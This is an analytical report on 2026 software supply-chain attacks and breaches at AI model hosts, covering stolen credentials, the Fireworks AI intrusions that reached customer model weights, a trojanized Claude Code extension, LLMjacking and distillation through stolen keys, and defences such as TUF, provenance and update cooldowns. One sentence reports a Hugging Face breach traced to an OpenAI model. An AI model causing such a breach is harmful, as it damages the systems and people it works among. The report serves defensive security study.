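On those victims' machines, the malware could monitor a stolen GitHub token and, in some circumstances, erase the home folder if the owner cancelled the token. It would therefore be safer to disconnect the infected machine before following the standard advice to cancel stolen tokens.

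### How far the attackers got

No public account of these incidents describes an attacker reaching a developer's model weights or training cluster. The evidence for earlier steps in the attacks varies by case.

| Incident | Did the attacker's code run? | Did credentials leave? | Were weights or training systems reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly build, December 2022 | Yes, on users' machines | Yes, the package sent out keys and small files | None reported |
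| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes, at an uncertain number of organisations | Yes, researchers have examined an archive of stolen data | None reported |
| Mercor, March 2026 | The company said the LiteLLM attack had affected it | An extortion group claimed company data | None reported |
| Axios at OpenAI, March 2026 | Yes, in the job that signs Mac apps | Probably not, according to OpenAI | OpenAI found no compromise of its systems or intellectual property |
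| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | No public count | The code could steal them, but there is no public count | None reported |
| TanStack at OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes, on two employees' devices | Yes, a limited amount from source-code repositories | OpenAI found no compromise of production systems or intellectual property |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes, at an unknown number of organisations | Yes, and the attacker tested some of them | None reported, though the attacker checked for access to hosted models |
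| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Probably on few machines | The code could steal them, but there is no public count | None reported |

The last column is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. OpenAI investigated and published its findings, but most of the organisations on CloudSEK's list have published nothing, and some may not know what the attackers took. The malware was also built to collect passwords, keys and settings rather than weights, which are vastly larger files for a leading model. These attacks therefore provide little evidence of how well developers protect their weights from attackers trying to steal them.

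A stolen credential may give access to the storage where a developer keeps its weights, and it works until someone revokes it. LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after the company accidentally published it. People other than the original thieves may also use stolen credentials. After the March attacks, the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which Akamai considers a serious escalation for anyone whose credentials TeamPCP already had.

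Researchers caught most of these attacks within minutes or hours, partly because the malware was easy to notice. It ran on every machine that installed it and copied whatever it could find, and at TanStack it broke the project's tests. A spy who wanted one AI developer's model weights could use the same kind of access to publish code that stays inactive outside that developer's machines, as the SolarWinds malware did at most of the organizations that installed it.

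## Breaches of companies that host and serve AI models

In October 2026 intruders twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, which stores and runs models for other companies. They came closer to model weights than any of the malicious software packages are known to have come. Fireworks has since confirmed that the breach affected customers' models, among other things. An attacker also obtained a key belonging to Cursor, a Fireworks customer, and from there reached the computers of software developers who had no dealings with Fireworks.

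### What a serving provider holds

A company that wants to use an AI model without buying accelerators can pay a serving provider to run it. The company's app sends each user's text to the provider along with an access key. The provider checks the key, runs the text through the model and sends back the answer. To do this, the provider needs a readable copy of the model's weights on its own machines.

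Fireworks works mainly with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence* offers to train these models further as well as run them, and displays the logos of Uber, Notion and Cursor among its customers. According to a statement published by the Canadian pension fund Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, 95% of Fireworks' output comes from models specialised in this way. The customer supplies examples of the work it wants done, and the provider continues training the open model on them. The provider then holds both the examples and the new weights.

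Specialised weights can be much smaller than a whole model. A common method called low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of corrections, known as an adapter. If one block of the model's weights is a table W with d rows and k columns, training produces two smaller tables, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The specialised model uses W + BA in place of W. The adapter for that block contains r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in the block. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers and the block about 67 million, so the adapter is about 0.4% of the block's size.

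For a hypothetical model of 140 gigabytes, adapters in this proportion would take up about half a gigabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying the whole model would take almost 19 minutes, but copying the adapters would take less than five seconds. A thief could then download the original model legally and combine the two. A customer with a small adapter therefore can't rely on detecting a theft by the size of the transfer.

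A provider may also keep records of what users typed and what the model answered, either because it logs requests or because a customer asks it to analyse them. Programs commonly read passwords and access keys from environment variables, which are settings stored outside the code, so a provider that runs a customer's programs often holds that customer's passwords and keys too. A customer may also give the provider a key to its own storage so that the two can exchange training data. An attacker who steals that key from the provider can then access the customer's storage.

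### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks noticed unauthorized use of its internal credentials. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* reports that these credentials gave access to the environment variables of a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to Greig, the investigators attributed the intrusion to a well-known criminal group seeking money, and found that the group had taken account and billing information and secrets (the keys and passwords that programs use).

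The second intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that provider to reach the machines and run their own program on them. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Fireworks noticed the activity the same day. Fireworks has not said who was responsible.

Companies often guard development machines, where engineers try things out, less closely than the systems that serve customers, but these machines evidently held customer data too. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal.

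Cancelling the credentials stolen from Fireworks in the first intrusion would not alone have prevented the second, because the intruders came in through the cloud company that owned the machines. Something taken in the first intrusion may have helped with the second, but nobody has published evidence of a link. For a customer such as Notion, the cloud company was a supplier's supplier, whose name it may not have known.

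### Whose model weights the intruders reached

In its early statements, Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to models. It changed this account on 9 November in an update to its security bulletin. Claims Journal quotes the bulletin as saying that the first intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. In its account of the second intrusion, Inc. Russia cites a statement from the same day that lists model weights, datasets and billing information without card numbers. Cedar News' *Fireworks AI breidt bekendmaking over datalek uit met datasets en modelgewichten* (2026) also describes the update as extending the earlier disclosure to datasets and model weights.

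The later account should replace the earlier one, because it came after a month of investigation and because a company has little reason to admit to a loss that didn't happen. Model weights were therefore among the data affected in the first intrusion, and probably in the second. "Affected" is too vague to establish how many models the intruders copied in full, and Fireworks has given no number.

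The weights lost in the first intrusion belonged to customers, since Fireworks describes the loss by customer account, but it hasn't named those customers. Uber, Notion and Cursor have described what they lost, and none is reported to have mentioned weights. Some of the weights on the development machines may have been Fireworks' own, because the second intrusion also exposed the company's internal data.

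The stolen weights were most likely private versions of public models. Fireworks trains and serves open models, so the thieves could have downloaded the starting weights for free, but not the changes made by a customer's own training. An "incomplete" model is presumably a copy saved partway through training, and it may work almost as well as the finished one if little training remained. Models can also reproduce parts of their training data word for word, so weights trained on private records are sensitive even if the model is unremarkable.

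No report suggests that the intruders obtained the weights of a leading closed model, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Even so, the case is the clearest public example of intruders reaching model weights through a supplier. The second intrusion went from a hosting company into its tenant's machines, the route Habryka had worried about in Anthropic's case.

### Uber's drivers and Notion's chats

Uber had stored driver data with Fireworks. da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor* that Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, which links Uber's loss to the first intrusion. Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks and found on 13 October that the intruders had accessed personal information. Uber's notices to drivers mention a security incident at a supplier with access to some of Uber's data.

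The first public count of affected drivers was 7,870, the total from notices filed in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. Inc. Russia later reported that Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers and that the data included names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers. Uber told reporters that it had not confirmed any misuse.

Notion makes software for notes and shared documents. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort users' AI requests into categories for a feature called Insights, which shows companies how their staff use AI. Fireworks told Notion about the breach on 2 November. UA.News reports that Notion at first believed only synthetic test data was involved. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed real customer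 records, and by 8 November the two companies had a confirmed list.

The Notion customer data compromised in the Fireworks AI hack consisted of transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer. The transcripts left out author names, workspace numbers and the results of any tools the AI had used. But they contained everything the users had typed, which could include passwords, details of unannounced products, or information that identified the writer even without a name attached.

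Notion's dates suggest the second intrusion, since Fireworks had warned Uber more than three weeks earlier, but UA.News describes the incident in the terms Fireworks used for the first. Whichever intrusion it was, Notion deleted its files at least ten days after the intruders got in, so the deletion could only prevent further theft.

### From a Fireworks key to Cursor's marketplace

Cursor, a company owned by SpaceX, makes a code editor with built-in AI assistants. In October an attacker used its editor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons, to spread malware. Cursor first disclosed the problem on 30 October, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) dates its full report to 13 November. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* gives the sequence:

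1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to an online storage area that the two companies used to share data. The attacker got this key from Fireworks.
2. The key allowed reading only, so the attacker copied what was there. The storage held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, in which users had worked with Cursor's AI assistants.
3. Some of these records contained passwords or access keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to log in to online services that Cursor's staff used.
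4. Those services held old source code, some support emails, usage figures and further credentials that users had sent to the support team. The attacker also obtained a credential for the marketplace.
5. On 29 October the attacker used that credential to replace the copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace's cache, the store of files from which users download.

The session records came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, which keeps a user's data out of AI training. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports Cursor's estimates that the records involved fewer than 0.05% of its users and the credentials in them fewer than 0.01% of its customers. The attacker needed only one credential that gave access to Cursor's own services. Cursor's employees presumably use their own editor, which would explain how such a credential got into the records.

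Cursor noticed unusual activity before the last step. It revoked the key it had given Fireworks, replaced the exposed credentials it knew about and switched off some internal services, but the attacker already had the marketplace credential. The Fireworks key could only read files, but those files contained other keys, so the supplier's access depended on what Cursor had put in the storage. A customer reviewing its suppliers would probably rank a read-only key as low risk.

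The altered extension was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, about 11 hours. It had the same identifier as the genuine one, so it looked to users like an ordinary update. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's estimate that at most 5,000 users received it. Cursor first warned about version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312.

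The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that it collected the user's name, the computer's name and address, and the names of its environment variables. To try to give the attacker access through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely, it then added the attacker's key to the computer's list of approved keys. It also tried to make the computer connect to the attacker's server so that the attacker could log in over that connection, because firewalls block outgoing connections less often than incoming ones.

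The attempt to gain remote login mostly failed because the code contained errors and switching on SSH requires administrator rights that an extension normally doesn't have. It was more likely to work on computers whose owners had already enabled SSH. Even where the login failed, the malware had still sent out information, added the key and installed a script that would keep trying to reconnect. Removing the extension did not remove the key or the script. The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on downloads, and the attacker must have been able to control considerably fewer computers.

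Rojas reports that Microsoft, after checking with Anthropic, said Anthropic had not been compromised and that neither Microsoft's marketplace nor the npm package index had carried the malicious files. As in the cPGuard attack, the attacker replaced the finished file at the last point before it reached the customer, without changing the source code or build system. The altered extension existed only in Cursor's cache, outside the public package indexes that researchers watch, which may be why it lasted for 11 hours.

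### A dozen platforms in one autumn

Fireworks was one of many companies to report a breach at that time. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, written for the security company Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine such companies by 30 October and added three by 3 November. The table gives the dates on their list and what they report about the cause of each breach.

| Platform | Date | What the company said about the cause |
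|---|---|---|
| Brev (NVIDIA) | 4–20 October | No technical details |
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Misused credentials |
| Andromeda | 9 October | Part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Misused credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Misused credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | An old system |
| Railway | 20 October | Intruder gained extra rights in its build system |
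| Warp | 23 October | A supplier |
| CommandCode | 28 October | Attempt to copy AI models' abilities |
| Chainstack | 29–31 October | No technical details |
| Northflank | 30 October | None listed |
| Trigger.dev | 1 November | No technical details |

Brev, which NVIDIA uses to give developers access to rented GPU machines, is the closest of these to model training. Tom's Hardware reported 16 days of unauthorised activity, during which the intruder may have obtained SSH keys for customers' virtual machines. The investigation found no evidence that anyone had misused the keys. An intruder with such a key could read whatever the key's owner could read on the machine, including a model in training. However, Brev's customers are more likely to rent a few GPUs than to train a leading model there.

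Wiz found no single flaw or shared supplier behind the breaches. Read and McCarthy see a common pattern in the intruders' search for environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI models. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp also reported signs of a swarm of AI agents. None of this establishes that one group was responsible, since several groups could have gone after the same keys at the same time because the same buyers were paying for them.

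The count also depends on which companies are included. Railway and Northflank host software of all kinds, and Chainstack's main business is running computers for blockchains. Wiz, which sells cloud security products, has an interest in presenting separate incidents as a campaign, although it made clear that most of the companies were still investigating and had published few details. For example, Lightning AI's PyTorch Lightning packages were compromised in April, and a credential stolen then could have been used in October, but the company has not reported such a link.

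The damage varied widely. Zeabur decided to close down because of its breach. A social media user alleged that someone had used keys stored at Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, and OpenCode users reported bills in the hundreds or thousands of dollars. Wiz treats these reports as anecdotal. Its list starts in October, so it leaves out the intrusion that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described in July. OpenAI traced that intrusion to its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

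### Two stolen keys that Wiz followed

Wiz had better evidence of what happened to keys after they were stolen. It tracked two keys that belonged to different organisations and gave access to models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Both had previously been used heavily from the systems of one of the breached platforms, which let Read and McCarthy connect them to a breach there.

Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. The test was a single request to a Claude model, part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. The tester tried Claude Fable 5.1 first, which didn't work, and then Opus 5.5, which did. For the next few days each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day. The requests on the two keys came about a minute apart, so a single program was probably checking that both still worked.

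In the first case, the quiet period lasted four days. The thief then sent one request to each of a long list of models from different companies, and all except Fable responded. A few hours later, a script checked the account's usage limits, and the main traffic began 22 seconds after that. The thief sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, or more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The key allowed requests to go to Amazon data centres around the world, so only about 6% hit a rate limit. Three quarters of the successful requests went to Anthropic's Opus models. The traffic stopped when the owner's side dealt with the key.

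The second case began with the same test and the same slow checking. Wiz chose both cases as examples, so they show how such a theft can develop but not how often it does. In the LiteLLM attack that October, Wiz saw the first tests of stolen keys after about four and a half hours, and here they came within half an hour. A platform that takes a day to warn its customers will usually be too late to prevent the first use of a key, but in the first case a warning within four days could have prevented nearly all of the traffic.

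Criminals call this practice LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's investigators had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the keys to others, who resell access to the models. Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025, so the two companies' reports are not fully independent.

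Stolen access can be used for distillation as well as resale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and OpenCode and CommandCode said the intruders were attempting it. The roughly 720,000 successful requests in Wiz's first case would produce a sizeable set of answers to train on, though Wiz does not report what the requests were for. A distilled model usually captures only some of the original's abilities, but it gives a rival part of what stolen weights would, without the need to break into the machines that hold them.

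### Standing trust and borrowed access

An intruder at a platform can sometimes reach customers' data without finding a stored key. Qubole runs large data-processing jobs on data that its customers keep in their own cloud accounts. An intruder got from Qubole into its customers' storage by using a standing trust between accounts, which services like this often rely on. To set up this trust, the customer creates a role in its account, lists what the role may read or change, and allows the supplier's account to use it. When the supplier's software has work to do, it requests the role from the cloud company and receives temporary credentials.

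As at TanStack, temporary credentials offer little protection, because an intruder who controls the supplier's account can keep requesting new ones. The cloud company receives valid requests from an account that the customer approved, much as Microsoft's cloud received valid sign-ins from ConnectWise's backup application. How exposed the customer is depends on what the role allows. If the role covers a whole storage account and the customer also keeps model weights there, the supplier can read the weights even though its work never involves them.

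Some suppliers have access to a model without having its weights. Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using it, partly through access that one of them had from working for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

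The Mythos Preview reports concern people who sent requests to the model, not people who copied its weights, so Anthropic could still monitor their use and cut it off. But Anthropic had restricted the model because of what users could do with it, and someone with a contractor's login may be able to do those things.

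## Tests of defences for updates and supplier accounts

Attackers breached several of the suppliers in these cases even though the suppliers already signed their code, used temporary keys or monitored their logs. Each of these measures stops some attacks but not others. The evidence on how well they work comes from experiments on update software, replays of past attacks, and incidents in which a measure failed.

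### Old versions and withheld updates

A valid signature doesn't show that a file is the latest version. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, studied what an attacker could do with genuine but outdated files against ten package managers, the programs that download and install software on Linux and similar systems. They assumed the attacker had no signing key but could answer a customer's download requests, for instance by running a mirror (an outside organisation's copy of the official download site).

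Three of the ten package managers checked no signatures, so the attacker could send them anything. Most of the others were open to a replay attack, in which the attacker offers an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw. This worked mainly on new installations, because most package managers would not replace a program with an older version. All ten were open to a freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps sending the same list of available software so that new patches never appear on it.

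The researchers tested how hard it was to run a mirror by inventing a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a fictitious administrator, and renting a server for $200 a month. All five Linux distributions they approached accepted the server as an official mirror, and the computers that downloaded from it included military and government ones.

The researchers used 13 days of requests to one mirror to estimate how many machines an attacker could have compromised, without attacking any themselves. They assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 outdated package versions. An attacker who could mix versions from different dates would have compromised up to about 900 machines, compared with fewer than 500 for one who had to offer a complete set from a single date. A signed list that carried a date and expired would have reduced the number to zero. The first two figures are rough upper limits because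 the researchers chose the 25 versions at random and couldn't tell new installations from updates.

Cappos and colleagues added signed, expiring lists to the package manager Stork, which increased overhead by 2–5%. But in 2009, Samuel and Cappos reported in *Package managers still vulnerable* that some of the most popular package managers still did not fully protect their users.

The private copy of NVIDIA's repository that supplies software to an isolated cluster is also a mirror. An intruder on the computer hosting it can't forge NVIDIA's signature, but could withhold a patch for months unless the cluster's servers check how old the package list is.

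### Separate roles and several keys

In 2010 Samuel, Cappos and two colleagues published the design of The Update Framework (TUF), which assumes that thieves will eventually steal some of a supplier's keys. It divides the signing among four roles:

- The root role lists the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys stay offline.
- The targets role signs the fingerprint and size of each software file.
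- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of these records, so that nobody can combine old ones with new ones.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest. The statement soon expires.

Under TUF, a customer's machine checks the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets record and then the file itself. It rejects anything that has expired or is older than what it has already seen. The timestamp key usually sits on an internet-connected server, where it is easiest to steal, but a thief with only that key can delay updates and can't get a malicious file installed. TUF would probably also have stopped the cPGuard attacker, who replaced files in OPSSHIELD's storage, if the targets keys had been kept elsewhere.

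TUF also allows a role to require several signatures. Suppose a supplier has three keys, any two of which can approve a release, and a thief has a chance p of stealing each one in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p at 5%, this is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. The supplier can also still publish if it loses one key.

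The improvement depends on the thefts being independent. LiteLLM's release pipeline required one engineer to start a release and another to approve it, which is a threshold of two. In October 2026, a single leaked password led the attacker to one engineer's token, which had enough rights to copy two more tokens. If every theft exposes all the keys, the risk goes back up to 5%. Now suppose the thefts are only partly linked: each key still has a 5% chance of being stolen, but two of those percentage points come from a leak that exposes all three keys. The chance of losing at least two keys is then about 2.3%, three times the figure for independent keys.

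Keeping each signing key on a separate hardware device held by a different person makes it less likely that all the keys will leak together. It doesn't help if all three people sign what the build server gives them. The SolarWinds attackers altered the update before the company signed it, so they never needed a signing key, and a second or third signature would also have been valid.

### Provenance and the TanStack packages

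Provenance records are meant to address that weakness by showing how a supplier built a file. On npm, the main index for JavaScript packages, the build service requests a short-lived certificate for the job it is running. It uses the certificate to sign a statement that lists the source repository, the release job and the code branch. Customers can then compare these details with what they expect.

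An exact comparison of repository names would have exposed LiteLLM's malicious container image in October, because the build record named the lookalike repository. A program will catch an extra hyphen that a person may overlook. However, the customer has to record the correct name beforehand, and many customers check only that some valid build record exists.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance, and exact comparison would not have caught them. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project that defines the SLSA levels of build security, explains that the records correctly named TanStack's repository, release job and main branch. The attacker's code ran inside the real release job and took its token.

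Several news reports, including one in The Hacker News, described these records as SLSA level 3, which RAND asks for at SL4. SLSA disputes this. npm's records meet level 2, which requires a hosted build service to produce and sign them. Level 3 also requires that one build can't plant files in a cache used by another, and that code running inside a build can't reach the signing secrets. TanStack's builds met neither condition.

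The attack is therefore not evidence that level 3 fails. SLSA argues that a build service meeting level 3 would have blocked it. This is plausible because the attacker's code got into the release job through a shared cache, but the project is defending its own standard and bases the claim on the standard's rules rather than on a test. Even a level 3 build service wouldn't reveal malicious code that a maintainer had approved. SLSA also points to a simpler warning that was missed, since both release jobs that published the malicious packages ended in failure. An alert for any package published by a failed job could have gone off within minutes.

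Customers can also look for a sudden loss of provenance (evidence of a package's origin), which may mean that someone published the package by hand with a stolen password. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker provenance than an earlier one. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and applied the rule to their 41 malicious releases. The rule caught 17, but the attackers could have used the access they had to add provenance and get 15 of those past it.

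The rule also blocked legitimate software. Of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, 16 would not install. Fourteen of those failed because of one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the package. pnpm reported the release as a possible takeover.

The rule can't help where a package never had provenance. Of the 1,654 npm packages that Santos-Grueiro counted as hijacked since April 2023, only 17.5% had published provenance before the attack, though that percentage depends heavily on a few large campaigns. The rule also flagged none of the 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through projects' own approved pipelines, as happened at TanStack.

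AI models could carry similar records. Chaudhuri and colleagues want a model's provenance to include its datasets and what the developer did to them, because altered data can change a model without a change to the code. In 2024 they reported that Hugging Face let developers sign their uploads but that few did, probably because managing signing keys was laborious and slowed uploading.

### Rebuilding from source

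A reproducible build gives the same file every time anyone repeats it from the same source code with the same tools. Ordinary builds often don't, because they insert the time or a folder name, or add files in an arbitrary order. Once the programmers have removed these differences, an independent party can rebuild the program on its own machines and compare the two files' fingerprints. Wheeler's compiler test depends on the same property.

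An independent rebuild would have caught the SolarWinds backdoor, since the attackers changed a source file only while the build server was compiling it. SLSA says rebuilding also catches poisoned caches, because they don't spread to the rebuilder's separate machines. But SolarWinds didn't publish its source code, so its customers couldn't have rebuilt the software themselves. They would have had to rely on SolarWinds to run a second, separate build system, or on an auditor with access to the code.

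The comparison also depends on which copy of the source code the rebuilder uses. In 2024, someone who had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, added a backdoor to it. Part of the malicious build script was in the released source archive but not in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

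Rebuilding helps least with NVIDIA's drivers and firmware and with model weights, which are among the components that matter most to an AI developer. The drivers and firmware include closed code that customers can't rebuild. Repeating a large training run to check the weights would cost about as much as the original run, and the new weights would probably still differ slightly, because accelerators can add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding.

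### Waiting before installing

Customers can avoid many malicious updates by waiting to install them, because somebody else usually finds the problem first. Programmers call this wait a cooldown. The table compares a 24-hour cooldown with some of the exposure times.

| Incident | Time available or undetected | Would a 24-hour wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
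| TanStack, May 2026 | Researchers noticed within about 20 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes as a container image | Yes for PyPI; for the image, only if the customer tracked the age of the file |
| Cursor's extension, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Only if the wait started when the file changed |
| cPGuard, November 2026 | About 70 minutes | Yes, if customers could delay its automatic updates |
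| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | More than eight months | No |

OpenAI says a setting of this kind would have prevented its two infected devices from downloading the TanStack malware, but the setting had not yet reached them.

A waiting period based on version numbers can fail if an attacker points an existing label to a different file. The attackers who compromised the Trivy scanner redirected old labels, so a check of the labels' age would have passed. In October, according to Help Net Security, the malicious LiteLLM image was also available under the labels "latest" and "main-stable", and a customer who always downloaded "main-stable" got it immediately. Specifying a file's exact fingerprint prevents this, because a different file has a different fingerprint.

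In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40. Both waits did much better than the provenance rule and needed no information about how the packages were built. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff reached a similar conclusion from ten attacks, in eight of which attackers had less than a week before someone intervened.

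Both collections are biased in favour of waiting because they contain only attacks that someone discovered and wrote about. In *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub says it expects its own cooldown feature to do little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. A spy targeting one AI developer is more likely to use these methods than a thief trying to steal as many passwords as possible quickly.

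Delaying updates also creates a free-rider problem. If all customers wait a week to install a new release, a fault that shows up only in use stays hidden until they all install it. This matters less when security researchers find the malicious packages, as they often did in the 2026 cases, because they examine new packages as soon as they appear. But attackers can adapt by writing code that looks harmless to a scanner and fetches its malicious part later.

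The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security patches. GitHub's updating tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary update, but it exempts security updates. The exemption works only for flaws that somebody has announced. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of how flaws spread between JavaScript packages, found that about 83.1% of flaws had a fix available before they were published, and that maintainers often release a fix without describing it as one. An updating tool would treat such a fix as an ordinary update and hold it back. The delay does little harm if the flaw stays secret until the wait ends, but it is dangerous if attackers work out the flaw from the fix before then.

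Most organisations install updates so slowly that a short deliberate wait would make little difference. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined the Java package index Maven. Projects that depended on a repaired package usually failed to install the fix before the flaw became public, and most of the delay occurred before anyone had proposed the update. The few projects that used Dependabot's ordinary updates were fastest. A company that automates its updates but waits three days before installing them would probably still patch sooner than one that relies on its staff to remember.

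*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot adopted its cooldown feature in the feature's first ten months. The most common setting was seven days. The study did not measure whether adopters suffered fewer attacks.

Some projects go further and pin their components, keeping them at exact versions until someone deliberately changes them. This gives limited direct protection, since a pinned package may depend on others that still update automatically. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) estimates that if 100 carefully chosen npm packages pinned their components, a malicious update would spread nearly 30% less on average. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their full list of pinned versions on to the projects that use them. Pinning also blocks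 security fixes until someone changes the version, whereas a cooldown only delays them.

### Controls on supplier accounts

Delaying updates and checking their signatures does not stop an intruder who logs in with a supplier's password. Customers can limit what the supplier's account may do, how long its keys last and when anyone may use it, and they can choose which activity sets off an alarm.

Narrow permissions have mostly failed because of how people set them up. The LiteLLM token needed only the right to propose changes but had all the rights of an owner. ConnectWise had one credential that worked for every client. Cursor limited Fireworks to reading one storage area, and the limit held, but the files in that area contained other passwords. A customer therefore has to check both the permission and the data it gives access to.

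Uber had also kept its supplier separate. According to Uber's notice, as summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to enter a cloud environment Uber had built for that supplier. The separation may have protected the rest of Uber's data, but the environment contained driving licence details, and Uber's alerts never fired. A correct password would not normally trigger alerts for failed logins or unknown accounts. To catch this kind of theft, a customer has to define the supplier's normal activity, such as the addresses it connects from and the number of files it reads in a day, and set alerts for departures from it.

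The dates suggest that faster notice would have helped more. In David's timeline, Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, the attacker used them on Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber heard from its supplier on 9 October. If Fireworks had warned all its customers on 6 October, Uber might have cut the connection in time.

Short-lived keys limit the damage even if nobody warns of the theft. A one-hour key stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average, while a key replaced every 90 days has 45 days left. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the thief began testing stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after taking them, when all one-hour keys would have expired. In the two cases that Wiz followed, the first test came within 30 minutes, so at least half of one-hour keys would still have worked. Temporary keys give little protection against an intruder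 inside the system that requests them, as at TanStack.

In a supervised session, a supplier's technician asks for access to a particular machine for a limited time, and one of the customer's employees approves the request. The technician connects through an intermediate server, which records the session and enters the password without revealing it. An intruder with only the technician's password would still need an employee to approve a request. Supervised sessions might have stopped the Russian hackers who used vendors' logins to reach power companies, but there is little public evidence on how often they work. The intermediate server is also a new target, because it can reach everything the technicians can. At the US Treasury, the intruder entered through the remote-support product itself. An employee also can't approve every action of a backup service that runs all night, as ConnectWise's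 did.

Logs determine what a victim can find out after an attack. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker deleted the records of the release job. Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software that was also a victim of the TanStack campaign, gave investigators from Mandiant direct access to search its logs. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, the investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code it delivers to users. Such a finding is only as reliable as the logs, so they need to be stored where an intruder with an engineer's account can't erase them.

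### Staged updates for isolated systems

An isolated cluster can combine most of these measures, because every update already has to pass through one place. A careful operator would proceed in stages:

1. A connected computer downloads the update and checks its signature, its provenance and its fingerprint against a copy obtained separately.
2. The operator holds it there for a set period, say seven days, and watches for warnings from other customers.
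3. Staff install it on test machines with the same hardware as the cluster but no model weights. They record any attempt to contact an outside address, including domain-name lookups.
4. Someone carries the approved files into the isolated area on media that never come back out, or sends them over a one-way link.
5. The operator updates a few servers first, then the rest, and keeps the previous version so that it can go back.

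The third stage could have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, but only if the test had run for more than two weeks, because the code could stay inactive for that long. The fifth stage is mainly useful against faulty or destructive updates, which do obvious damage at once.

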